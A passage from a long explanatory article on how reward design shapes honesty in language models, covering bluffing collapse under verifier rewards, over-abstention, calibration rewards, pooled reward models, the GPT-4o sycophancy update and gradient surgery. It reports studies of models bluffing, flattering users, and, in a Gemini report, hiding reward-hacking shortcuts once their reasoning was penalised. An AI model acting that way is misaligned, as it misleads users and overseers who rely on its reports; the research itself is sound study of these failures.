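The model becomes more honest if this is positive. Dividing by W_t · b gives the condition in the paper:

p̃r/b > 1 + κ, where κ = s · W_o · d / (W_t · b)

- W_t is the sum of h(1 − h) over the buggy functions, and W_o is the same sum over the correct ones. Both shrink as the verdicts become unanimous.
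- p̃ is the success rate of attempts, weighted towards the buggy functions on which the model still gives both verdicts.
- s is the effect of an update on a correct function on the verdict for a buggy one, relative to the effect of an update on another buggy function. It is 0 if nothing carries over and 1 if the model treats all functions alike.
- κ is the extra margin that honesty needs because of the correct functions. It was 0.92 and 0.98 for the two code models before training.

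The condition is a first-order approximation that uses average effects between functions. It predicts the direction of the next step, but the outcome of a run depends on how p̃ and κ change during training.

### What happened in training

Bottman and Oblomkov trained models of 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters in seven settings, four with logic, two with code and one with mathematics. They counted a run as collapsed if, at the end, the model gave the honest verdict at most 20% of the time. No run with pr/b above 1 collapsed, but some of those runs still ended badly, as with one of the code models. Before training, this model called 66% of buggy functions buggy and 80% of correct functions correct.

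| pr/b | Buggy called buggy, step 10 | Step 30 | Step 100 | Correct called correct, step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 22% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 1.25 | 26% | 0% | 39% | 97% |
| 2 | 51% | 70% | 74% | 79% |
| 3 | 87% | 100% | 93% | 45% |

At 1.25, the model almost stopped reporting bugs before it began to recover. The formula predicts this dip because κ starts large and falls as the model settles its verdicts on correct functions. Honesty in logic runs just above the threshold dipped less, from 99% to 84–94%, then returned to 94–98%. When the researchers trained the code model only on buggy functions, which makes κ zero, it reported 92% of bugs at step 10, but by step 30 it no longer called any correct function correct.

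The row for a ratio of 3 shows the opposite problem. The reward for finding bugs was so large that it also affected verdicts on correct functions, and the model called about half of them buggy. The second code model also called only 52% of correct functions correct. The formula had given an upper limit of about 2.2 on the ratio for both models. So raising the reward for the honest verdict helps only up to a point, and testing only buggy functions would not reveal the errors on correct ones.

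Two reward schemes can also have the same expected value at the start and lead to opposite results. The researchers replaced the checker with a lottery that rewarded honest verdicts at random, as often as the starting model's attempts passed the check. They ran both on a logic task at pr/b = 0.95, slightly below the threshold. Honesty dipped and then recovered in all four runs with the checker, ending at 68% to 85%, but ended at 1% or less in all four lottery runs.

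The checker rewards only valid attempts, so the model learns to make better ones, whereas the lottery does not train it to improve. With the checker, the model's success rate rose from 0.77 to about 0.87, which brought the ratio above 1 before the attempts died out. Bottman and Oblomkov call this a race between attempts getting better and bluffs crowding them out.

The collapsed logic models are also dishonest under the definition that compares statements with beliefs. Before training, the researchers fitted a simple classifier to the model's internal activity to tell whether a statement followed from the rules. After the collapse, the same classifier still ranked the two kinds of statement correctly 92% to 99% of the time, while the model answered that nearly all of them followed.

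### Generous, then cut

A developer may want to reward honest attempts less than the starting model needs, perhaps to stay below the ceiling. Bottman and Oblomkov suggest first training with the checker at a generous ratio, then measuring the success rate again. The developer can lower the reward once the new success rate times r/b is above 1.

In the easier logic task, one model trained for 100 steps at pr/b = 3 before the ratio was cut to 0.95. By then the success rate had risen from 0.77 to 0.866, so the ratio calculated with the new rate was 1.06. The model stayed 89% to 99% honest for another 100 steps. In models trained at 0.95 from the start, honesty fell to between 6% and 48% before recovering.

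The benefit was larger on the harder logic task. The generous phase rewarded only verified answers, which raised the success rate from 0.66 to 0.77. The researchers then lowered r/b to 1.39, giving a ratio of 0.92 for the original model and 1.07 for the improved one. Over 160 steps, three runs from the improved model never fell below 67% honest and ended at 78% to 82%. Three runs from the original model fell to between 4% and 15% honest and ended at 20% to 47%.

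The evidence comes from one generous model per task, so the schedule may be less reliable elsewhere. The principle is still useful for any fixed weight, because the same payoff can be too low at the start of training and high enough later.

### Models that always abstain

In the mathematics task, "I don't know" has the guaranteed payoff, so the risk is that the model abstains even when it knows the answer. Adding c to the rewards 1, 0 and −c doesn't affect the comparison between them. It gives 1 + c for a correct answer, c for an abstention and 0 for an error, so r = 1 + c and b = c. The condition pr/b > 1 then becomes Chow's rule.

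The starting model, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen, was right on 70.1% of grade-school problems when it answered, so the predicted threshold for c was 0.701/0.299, or about 2.34. With c at a quarter of the threshold, the two trained models abstained on 1% and 3% of test problems. At four times the threshold, both abstained on at least 99%, including every problem the starting model had solved in all eight attempts. A run at 1.25 times the threshold still answered 94% of the problems, because its accuracy rose above the required 75% soon enough during training.

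Under Chow's rule, a model would never abstain on a problem it always solves. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, explain how training can make a model do so anyway. In their account, this can happen when answering everything loses points on average and the decision to abstain depends on features shared by many questions. The model then learns to abstain on hard questions and carries this over to easy ones.

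One might expect the KL penalty to prevent this. Let v be the log-odds of answering, so that the model answers with probability P = σ(v), and let v₀ be their starting value. The reward and the KL penalty together change v in proportion to

P(1 − P) · [m − β(v − v₀)]

where m is the average score from answering and β is the weight on the KL penalty. The factor P(1 − P) multiplies both terms. When the model answers only once in a thousand times, the KL penalty's pull is about a thousandth of what it would otherwise be.

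Che and colleagues tested this with a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a mixture of easier and harder trivia questions. On 500 test questions from the easier part, the model's median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps. When they forced the model to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time. When they removed the reward updates from the hard questions as a control, the median stayed at 1.000. A 7-billion-parameter model's probability of answering also collapsed within ten steps and took more than 6,000 steps to recover.

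A developer could easily miss the collapse. As the model gives fewer wrong answers, the average reward rises from a negative value towards zero, which looks like progress.

Standard GRPO adds another problem because it divides by the group's standard deviation. When the model rarely answers, a group of G responses usually contains at most one answer. That answer's advantage is √(G − 1) if it is right and −√(G − 1) if it is wrong, whatever the penalty c. The effective penalty is therefore 1, and the threshold is 50%. A developer who sets c = 4.5 intends a threshold of 82%, but when answers are this rare, the model learns to answer questions it has only a 51% chance of getting right.

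This helps explain why results with the three-level reward disagree. Che and colleagues point out that *TruthRL* uses c = 1, so GRPO's division doesn't change its intended threshold, and that its training data may not make answering worse than abstaining on average. Under a harsher penalty, a model can sometimes recover from over-abstaining. In the puzzle experiment at c = 10, abstention on easy problems rose to 97% around step 80 and fell to 10% by step 300. Bottman and Oblomkov suggest that accuracy improved fast enough for the model to recover at c = 10, but not at c = 20.

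### Rewarding stated confidence

Another approach is to have the model answer every question and state how confident it is, then hide the low-confidence answers later. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) trains models with the reward

z − (q − z)²

where z is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence. The squared term is called the Brier score. Apart from constants, this is the reward that Liu and Wang used for each claim in long answers.

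An answer with a chance p of being right earns its highest average reward, p², when q = p. The model therefore does best by stating its confidence accurately and choosing the answer most likely to be right. Without the first term, the highest average reward would be −p(1 − p), which is zero for an answer that is certainly right or certainly wrong, so a model could get a perfect score by giving a wrong answer with zero confidence.

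*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports that a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the Brier score alone got 0.00% of the medium-difficulty questions right and had almost perfect calibration. When training also included a correctness term, the model got 63.2% right, and its stated confidence differed from its actual accuracy by about four percentage points on average.

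*The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) identifies a weakness in the combined reward, which gives zero to any answer stated with zero confidence, whether it is correct or wrong. The paper proposes a version in which a correct answer always earns at least 1 and a wrong one at most 0. Che and colleagues similarly recommend giving correctness more weight than calibration. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns that a logarithmic calibration penalty, which has no upper limit, can make a wrong answer with near-zero confidence more attractive than an honest attempt.

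The calibration reward is related to the reward for saying "I don't know". For a threshold t, the three-level reward can be rescaled so that a correct answer earns 1 − t, a wrong one −t and an abstention 0. A model with stated confidence q answers whenever t is below q. Averaging its reward over all thresholds from 0 to 1 gives qz − q²/2, where z is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. This is half the calibration reward. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses this relation to train for every threshold at once.

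Che and colleagues found that this kind of training avoided the collapse. In their 1.5-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, and the share of questions the model was confident enough to answer rose from 47% to about 80%. But they read confidence from the model's internal activity and did not test confidence stated in words. Liu and Wang's model stated its confidence in words, but most of the values were too similar for a threshold to separate.

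The comparison by Mohamadi and colleagues favours the three-level reward. When errors carried no penalty, their models did as well on competition mathematics as a model trained to state its confidence, and they did better when errors were penalised. Training a separate model for each penalty may therefore be worth the extra training if the stakes are known and training stays stable.

### Can one price suit every question?

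In theory, a single penalty for "I don't know" can suit questions of any difficulty. Under Chow's rule, the model answers only when its chance of being right meets a threshold that is the same for every question, so it answers easy questions and abstains on hard ones.

In practice, the model has to estimate that chance. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off when the estimates contain errors, and proposes different thresholds for different classes. Suppose a model is 80% confident in its answers to a history question and a medical one, but answers given with that confidence are right 80% of the time in history and only 60% in medicine. At c = 3, it should answer only the history question. To do that, it needs a higher threshold for medicine or better estimates.

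Training may also fail to make the model distinguish between questions as sharply as Chow's rule requires. In the grade-school mathematics run with a 75% accuracy threshold, the model abstained on only 11% of the problems it had originally solved in at most five of eight attempts, though some of these had probably become easier for it during training.

Differences in stakes are a more basic problem because they change c. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) points out that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the capacity of an elevator. A penalty suitable for the elevator would make the model too cautious about acronyms. In the puzzle experiment, the model trained without a penalty scored highest when errors carried no penalty, at 0.84 points per question. When each error lost 20 points,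 it scored −2.36, while the model trained at c = 10 scored 0.56.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in each question so that one model can adapt to it. They report that GPT-5-mini, which often abstained on the ordinary test, became more accurate than o4-mini when the prompt explained the scoring. Training a model to respond to a stated penalty has been less successful so far. Mohamadi and colleagues put a random penalty from 0 to 10 in each mathematics prompt and used it in the reward. The model's abstention rate varied by only 8 percentage points between the lowest and highest penalties, compared with 34 points for separately trained models. A model trained at the average penalty of 3.6 did slightly better.

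The researchers got better results from the separate models by using them in sequence. The most cautious model tries each problem first, and if it abstains, the problem goes to a model trained with a lower penalty. With four models, from c = 10 down to c = 1, the system got 88.5% of the mathematics problems right and 6.9% wrong, and abstained on 4.6%. Adding the model trained without a penalty removed nearly all the remaining abstentions, but raised correct answers by only 1.4 percentage points and wrong ones by 3.1.

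## What weights are in force when nobody has set them?

A developer who never explicitly sets w still ends up with some balance between honesty and helpfulness. If one reward model learns from a mix of human judgments about both, those judgments determine the tradeoff between them. If the training target leaves out honesty, honesty has a weight of zero. Adding a new reward to an existing sum reduces the influence of the older rewards, even though their stated weights stay the same.

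### One reward model for several questions

A reward model learns from raters' choices between pairs of answers, usually without their reasons. One rater may have picked the more useful answer and another the more truthful one. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls this missing information hidden context. It can include who the rater was, what errors the rater tends to make and which quality the developer asked about.

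They prove that a reward model trained in the standard way on such data ranks answers by their Borda count. The name comes from a voting rule that gives a candidate one point for each rival a voter ranks lower. Here, an answer's Borda count is essentially the average share of comparisons it wins against the other possible answers. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random and a model flexible enough to give every answer its own score.

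Suppose raters compare the four answers to the question about the small-town bridge, using the scores from the original example. They judge by honesty in 45% of the comparisons and by helpfulness in 55%, and toss a coin when two answers tie. The table shows how often each answer wins.

| Answer | Against "1887" | Against the hedge | Against "I don't know" | Against the anecdote | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
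| "1887", stated flatly | – | 55% | 55% | 77.5% | **62.5%** |
| "Probably the 1880s, but I'm not sure" | 45% | – | 77.5% | 45% | 55.8% |
| "I don't know" | 45% | 22.5% | – | 45% | 37.5% |
| A flat year with a made-up anecdote | 22.5% | 55% | 55% | – | 44.2% |

The bluff wins, although a weighted sum with w = 0.45 would have scored the hedge at 0.78 and the bluff at about 0.50. The share of honesty comparisons therefore does not work like w.

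Removing the anecdote from the pool takes away the bluff's easiest win, so the bluff's average falls to 55%, while the hedge's rises to 61.3%. The hedge is now the best answer, although no rater has changed a verdict. Under an explicit weighted sum, removing one answer never changes the order of the others.

In this smaller pool, the bluff still beats each of its rivals in 55% of comparisons. Voting theorists call such an option a Condorcet winner, and *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists failing to choose one as a known failure of the Borda rule. Here, that failure happens to favour honesty. The survey also cites Dai and Fleisig's observation that elections have a fixed list of candidates, whereas a language model changes as developers collect data. If each round of comparisons uses answers from the current model, the implicit balance between honesty and helpfulness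 can shift between rounds.

Raters can also exploit the rule by misreporting what they think. In the four-answer vote, the raters judging honesty see no difference between the bluff and the anecdote. If they always voted for the anecdote in that pairing, the bluff's average would drop to 55% and the hedge would win with 55.8%. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that raters who care about the outcome have this kind of incentive.

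### A weighted sum of ranks

The Borda count is itself a weighted sum, but it adds up ranks instead of scores. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that it equals an answer's percentile among all the possible answers, averaged over the hidden contexts. With two standards of judgement, that gives

pooled score = s · honesty percentile + (1 − s) · helpfulness percentile

where s is the share of comparisons that raters judged on honesty.

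Percentiles ignore how far apart two answers' scores are. If honesty is a yes-or-no judgement and ties count half, an honest answer's honesty percentile is always 50 points above a false one's, however many answers in the pool are honest. A false answer therefore outranks an honest one when its helpfulness percentile is more than 50s / (1 − s) points higher. At s = 0.3, that is about 21 points, which a little extra polish could provide if most answers in the pool are about equally helpful.

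The paper gives the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users are from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose these users make up 80% of the total and lose one point each from seeing the information, while the other 20% gain ten points each. The average user gains 1.2 points, but users prefer the answer without the information in 80% of comparisons, so the reward model scores that answer higher. The effects of honesty may be similarly uneven, because a false answer can be harmless to most readers and dangerous to a few.

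A reward model trained on pooled comparisons still ranks answers by their average value if the disagreement between raters is random and has the same distribution for every answer. But Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can recover that ranking in every case from comparisons alone, because comparisons record which answer won but not by how much.

Their experiment used a public dataset from Anthropic. Raters had judged half of the comparisons on which answer was more helpful and honest, and the other half on which was more harmless. No comparisons judged honesty alone, so its weight depended on how each rater balanced it against helpfulness. The researchers trained one reward model on each half and a third on both, then tested all three on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer.

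| Training data | Scores the harmful answer above the safe one | Agrees with raters about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful and honest | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmless | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model fell between the other two, at a point that depended on the mix of data. These results are for reward models, and nobody trained a chatbot on those models. The results also concern a conflict with harmlessness, so they don't show how raters traded honesty against helpfulness within the first half.

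A developer who has recorded which question each rater answered can train separate reward models and choose the weights openly. For cases where there is no such record, Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer. In one version, the text of the answers explained 89% and 77% of the variation in scores on the two separate halves of the data, but only 53% on the combined data, a sign that raters were applying different standards. In another version, ranking answers by the low end of the predicted range reduced the jailbreak rate to 13.4%, with helpfulness accuracy at 66.2%. Without this ranking, the same version had a jailbreak rate of 32.1%, which was worse than the ordinary combined model's.

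### Qualities left out of the target

Pooled data gives honesty an accidental weight, but some training targets give it none. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies what happens to qualities that a designer cares about but leaves out of the target. In its model, the designer cares about L qualities, and the target, or proxy, depends on fewer than L of them. More of any quality is always better, but limited resources prevent all of them from increasing forever. An optimiser changes the world step by step until the proxy is as high as it can go.

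Their first theorem is that if this process settles, every omitted quality ends at its minimum. If an omitted quality were still above its minimum, the optimiser could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise something in the proxy, so the proxy would not yet be at its highest.

One of their examples is a system that recommends content. The designer cares equally about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. None of the four values can fall below zero, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose the first two start at 2 and the last two at 6, for a total of 16. If the proxy counts only revenue and engagement, the system can first use spare resources to raise each of them to about 3.7, which lifts the total to 19.5. A designer who checked during this stage would see only improvement. Raising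 revenue and engagement further requires reducing diversity and well-being. At the proxy's maximum, revenue and engagement are about 7.1 each, the other two are zero, and the total is 14.1, lower than at the start.

The second theorem gives conditions under which optimising any incomplete proxy eventually pushes total value below any given level. Loosely, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and at least one quality the proxy omits must be able to fall very low. The loss typically comes from diminishing returns, because each extra unit of revenue is worth less than the last and requires giving up more of everything else.

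These assumptions fit language models only partly. More helpfulness doesn't always mean less honesty, as the question about the capital of France shows. Honesty also can't fall indefinitely, because a model can't do worse than lie every time. Developers stop training long before the limit, or use a KL penalty to limit how far the model changes. Accuracy fell in the models that Ibrahim and colleagues trained only for warmth, but it stayed far above its minimum. The NeurIPS 2020 meta-review of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* also records a concern about how far the paper's results apply to current systems.

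A later objection is that the paper considers only proxies that ignore some quality completely. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, attribute this objection to Neth, who suggested studying proxies that respond to every quality but are simpler than human values. Cross and colleagues find conditions under which such a proxy can still be catastrophic, meaning that enough optimisation brings true value down to its minimum. Giving honesty some positive weight therefore does not rule out this outcome.

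In another of their models, the world has a finite number of states and people consider none of them perfect. A mistake about a single state is then enough for catastrophe. They illustrate this with a railway controller that values three of four switch settings exactly as people do but gives the highest score to the fourth, which causes a crash. A catastrophic target can therefore pass a very strict check, though the theorem doesn't show how often training would produce one.

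The strength of optimisation also matters. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, found that in a wide range of simulated environments, optimising an imperfect reward often improved true performance up to a critical point and then lowered it. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves a similar result for capability, in which a sufficiently capable agent causes a catastrophe by optimising a proxy that a more limited agent could use to do some good. Even strong optimisation doesn't always cause harm, though. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) defines a case in which the proxy stays informative and the true goal keeps rising towards its maximum.

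Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. The first is to make the optimiser leave the omitted qualities exactly as they were. Any gain on a suitable proxy is then a real gain, but this requires some way of protecting qualities that nobody has listed. The second is to keep revising the proxy so that it contains whichever qualities currently matter most for the resources they use. They prove that this leads to steady improvement if the optimiser doesn't waste resources and doesn't move faster than people can revise the proxy.

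### The GPT-4o update

AI companies regularly revise their targets, and a revision can cause the problem it is supposed to prevent. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter users, validate their doubts and urge them to act impulsively. OpenAI first blamed too much focus on short-term feedback, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and gave a fuller account on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

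According to that account, OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving the model's memory of past conversations and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the influence of its primary reward, which had been limiting the model's sycophancy.

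Small changes to a reward can add up to reverse which of two answers scores higher, even when neither change would do so alone. Suppose the primary reward scores a candid answer 0.3 points above a flattering one, and two new changes each shift the difference by 0.2 points toward the flattering answer. Either change alone leaves the candid answer ahead by 0.1, but both together put the flattering answer ahead by 0.1, although nobody has changed the weight on the primary reward. Testing each change separately would not reveal the reversal.

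The tests of the finished model did not reveal it either. OpenAI's standard evaluations generally looked good, but none of those it used to decide on releases tracked sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. But OpenAI lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among the measures it uses in such trials, so the trial partly rewarded the same behaviour as the new training signal. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive results from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

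The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began fully restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI then promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat problems such as deception and made-up answers as reasons to block a release. It had earlier said it would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

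OpenAI's account doesn't give the weights before or after the update, or identify the primary signal. It also reports no ablation, an experiment that removes one change at a time from the final mix to see which mattered. Without one, the thumbs signal is only a plausible main cause. That signal may have had too much weight, or it may have varied more than the primary signal and so dominated at a modest weight, as the readability reward did in the translation experiments. The changes to memory or data may have contributed more than the reward. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and says only that each change "may have played a part".

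### Penalising what a model admits

Training can also end up penalizing honesty itself. In October 2026, Google published Dragan and Popa's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* alongside the longer *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*. They describe a training run in which a penalty for reward hacking (earning the reward without properly doing the task) was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning, the text in which it works through a problem before answering.

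*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the report's figures for a small run that was not part of any production model. During training, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent, but features of solutions that suggest a shortcut became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the 26% increase applies to the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end. The number the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while the number it did mention fell only from about 89 to 80. Much of the 61% drop would then come from the model writing less about each shortcut, which would also make the remaining mentions easier to overlook.

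The formula for training with a KL penalty helps to explain why a larger penalty on admitted shortcuts would not have solved the problem. Suppose the model can make a proper attempt, take a shortcut and admit it, or take the shortcut silently. Penalizing the admission lowers the reward for the second option only. Each option's probability is proportional to q · exp(R/β), so the odds of a silent shortcut relative to a proper attempt don't change. Both gain probability from the admitted shortcut in proportion to what they already have. If silent shortcuts get a higher reward than proper attempts, they can easily gain most of it.

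In effect, the penalty put a negative weight on being open about shortcuts. A reward labelled "honesty" could do the same if the scorer deducts points for guesses the model admits to but misses the ones it doesn't. To discourage guessing itself, the scorer needs evidence that doesn't depend on the admission, such as an answer key or a check of the finished solution.

Google's evidence that the penalty caused the change is that mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the visible reasoning was no longer scored. This is a single after-the-fact comparison between small runs, and the silent share depends on how well Google could detect shortcuts that the model didn't mention. The effect is still in the direction we would expect from the payoffs, and Google cites this result as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

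### Weights in the fine-tuning data

Some of the balance may be in place before reinforcement learning begins. In *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team started with versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had been through only the first stage of training. The team fine-tuned them on Gemini's usual mixture of example answers, without reinforcement learning, and compared them with the released models. The results were very similar on tests of behaviors including unsafe answers, unnecessary refusals and cheating on a programming task.

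If honesty behaves like these properties, the make-up of the example answers could matter more for Gemini than the weights in the later reward. A developer could then adjust w and see little change, because the example answers had already established how the model responds to uncertainty or pressure. The team limits its finding to Gemini and says it may not hold for future versions. A commenter on the post suggested instead that Google's reinforcement learning for safety wasn't very effective. It is also unclear how much of the result comes from the first stage of training, since the published comparison does not separate that stage's effect from the effect of reinforcement learning.

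Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. The researchers have tested it on several training set-ups. A measurement of this kind could show developers the effective weight of each reward on honesty, including rewards that were never meant to affect it.

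## Does gradient surgery remove the conflict?

All the weights discussed so far, stated or accidental, act through the sum of gradients that the optimiser uses to update the model's parameters. Gradient surgery changes the objectives' gradients before adding them, so that they stop opposing one another. Researchers developed it for networks that learn several tasks at once, such as labelling a street scene and estimating depth, and have since adapted it to language models.

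### Two gradients that disagree

Suppose a model has two parameters, and the gradient is (3, 0) for helpfulness and (−1, 1) for honesty. Each gradient is the direction in which its objective improves fastest. A small step changes an objective by the inner product of the step and that objective's gradient, which we find by multiplying their matching coordinates and adding the results. The inner product of the two gradients is 3 · (−1) + 0 · 1 = −3. Because it is negative, a small step along either gradient makes the other objective worse, which is the definition of gradient conflict.

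The plain sum of the gradients is (2, 1). A step in that direction changes helpfulness by 2 · 3 + 1 · 0 = 6 and honesty by 2 · (−1) + 1 · 1 = −1. Honesty gets worse even though the two objectives have equal weights.

A small step along the sum of the gradients harms honesty because of both the angle between them and their difference in length. If they had the same length, the step would never harm either objective. At this angle, it harms honesty whenever the helpfulness gradient is more than 1.41 times as long as the honesty gradient. Here the helpfulness gradient has a length of 3 and the honesty gradient a length of 1.41, a ratio of about 2.1.

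Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, argue that conflict isn't harmful on its own, because a step along the average gradient still improves the average objective. They expect harm when one gradient is also much larger than the other and the loss curves sharply. The step then improves the dominant objective less, and worsens the other more, than the gradients predict.

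### Three ways to change the update

Yu and colleagues' method, PCGrad, removes from each gradient the part that points against the other. The helpfulness gradient becomes

(3, 0) − (−3/2) · (−1, 1) = (1.5, 1.5)

where −3 is the inner product and 2 is the squared length of the honesty gradient. In the same way, the honesty gradient becomes (−1, 1) − (−3/9) · (3, 0) = (0, 1). Their sum is (1.5, 2.5), which improves helpfulness by 4.5 and honesty by 1. If the gradients don't conflict, PCGrad leaves them alone.

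The multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) comes from Désidéri (2012), and Sener and Koltun (2018) applied it to multi-task learning. It finds the weighted average of the gradients that has the shortest length. Here that average is 0.29 · (3, 0) + 0.71 · (−1, 1), or about (0.18, 0.71), which improves both objectives by the same amount, 0.53.

*Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) introduced a third method, CAGrad. It starts from the average gradient, here (1, 0.5), and can shift it by up to c times the average gradient's length. Within that limit, it chooses the update that makes the smaller of the two objectives' gains as large as possible. At c = 0.4 the result is (0.68, 0.82), which improves both objectives. At c = 0.2 the shift is too small, and honesty still gets worse.

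The updates differ in length, so the table compares steps of length 1. The last column gives the weight w on honesty at which an ordinary weighted sum would point in the same direction.

| Method | Update | Helpfulness | Honesty | Total | Equivalent w |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | (2, 1) | +2.68 | −0.45 | 2.24 | 0.50 |
| CAGrad, c = 0.4 | (0.68, 0.82) | +1.93 | +0.12 | 2.05 | 0.62 |
| PCGrad | (1.5, 2.5) | +1.54 | +0.34 | 1.89 | 0.65 |
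| MGDA | (0.18, 0.71) | +0.73 | +0.73 | 1.46 | 0.71 |

Any w between 0.6 and 0.75 would have improved both objectives on this step. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) proves more generally that PCGrad is equivalent to rescaling the objectives' losses at every step. Gradient surgery is therefore still a weighted sum, with weights that depend on the current gradients. It makes slower progress on the total, because a step of a given length raises the total fastest when it follows the gradient of the plain sum.

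### Where these methods stop

If the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions, PCGrad and MGDA both give an update of zero. With (3, 0) for helpfulness and (−1, 0) for honesty, PCGrad projects each gradient to zero, and MGDA finds a mixture of length zero. The plain sum would still give an update in the direction (2, 0).

In the short story example, if the model can give only the flattering or the blunt answer, flattering one percentage point more users raises average helpfulness by 0.007 and lowers average honesty by the same amount, so the two gradients are exact opposites. Under PCGrad or MGDA, a model that starts out flattering 90% of users stays at 90%, and one that starts at 10% stays at 10%. Neither method has a setting that specifies which of these outcomes is right.

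A policy is Pareto stationary if no small change to it improves every objective. Every Pareto-optimal policy is Pareto stationary, but a Pareto-stationary policy may be far from optimal, and MGDA can stop at any Pareto-stationary policy. Yu and colleagues prove that, for two convex losses and small enough steps, PCGrad either reaches the minimum of their unweighted sum, the same total that ordinary training reaches, or stalls where the two gradients are exactly opposed.

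With three objectives, such as honesty, helpfulness and harmlessness, the result also depends on the order of the projections, which PCGrad picks at random. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* notes that this randomness is important in practice, and says this hints that removing the conflicting part may not always be correct.

### Protecting one objective

A developer who cares more about one objective can leave its gradient intact and change only the other. *SafeGrad* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) does this to protect a model's safety training when customers fine-tune the model on their own data. If we protect honesty in the same way, the helpfulness gradient becomes (1.5, 1.5) as before, but the honesty gradient stays at (−1, 1). The update is (0.5, 2.5), which improves honesty by 2, the same amount as the honesty gradient would alone. Helpfulness still improves by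 1.5 here, but it would fall if the honesty gradient were weighted above 1.5.

Yi and colleagues fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model on 1,000 examples, most of them from a task that labels film reviews as positive or negative. The rest were harmful requests with harmful answers. As the harmful share rose from zero to 100%, the cosine between the customer's gradient and the safety gradient fell from 0.02 to −0.16. (The cosine is the inner product divided by both lengths, so it runs from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction.)

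They then asked the trained models 1,000 harmful questions and counted the unsafe replies. All the defences in the table had 100 safety examples available.

| Training | Unsafe replies, 5% harmful data | Unsafe replies, 20% harmful data | Task accuracy, 20% harmful data |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 34.9% | 54.1% | 94.4% |
| Safety examples mixed in | 3.1% | 32.7% | 93.8% |
| SafeGrad, imitating safe answers | – | 11.7% | 93.7% |
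| SafeGrad with a KL term | 3.3% | 4.4% | 93.5% |

The KL term keeps the model close to its original answers on the safety prompts, and it accounts for the drop from 11.7% to 4.4%. The drop from 32.7% to 11.7% may come from the projection, the difference in weights, or both. If every example counts equally, 100 safety examples mixed with 1,000 others get about 9% of the weight. SafeGrad adds the safety gradient at full strength in every step, which gives it half. The main results include no run with the same KL term and weight but no projection, so we can't tell from them how much the projection contributed. The full method used 3.8 times as much GPU memory-time as undefended training, partly because the KL term requires a second copy of the model.

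In *A Better Spur Should Start From Each Objective*, Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) extend the idea of protected objectives to a ranking. Their model picks out technical terms on a shop's product pages and explains them. Completeness and accuracy rank highest, and the method is meant to remove any part of a lower-priority gradient, such as the one for user interest, that interferes with them. An 8-billion-parameter model reached 94.11% completeness and 73.43% accuracy, improvements of 10.53% and 2.92% over GRPO.

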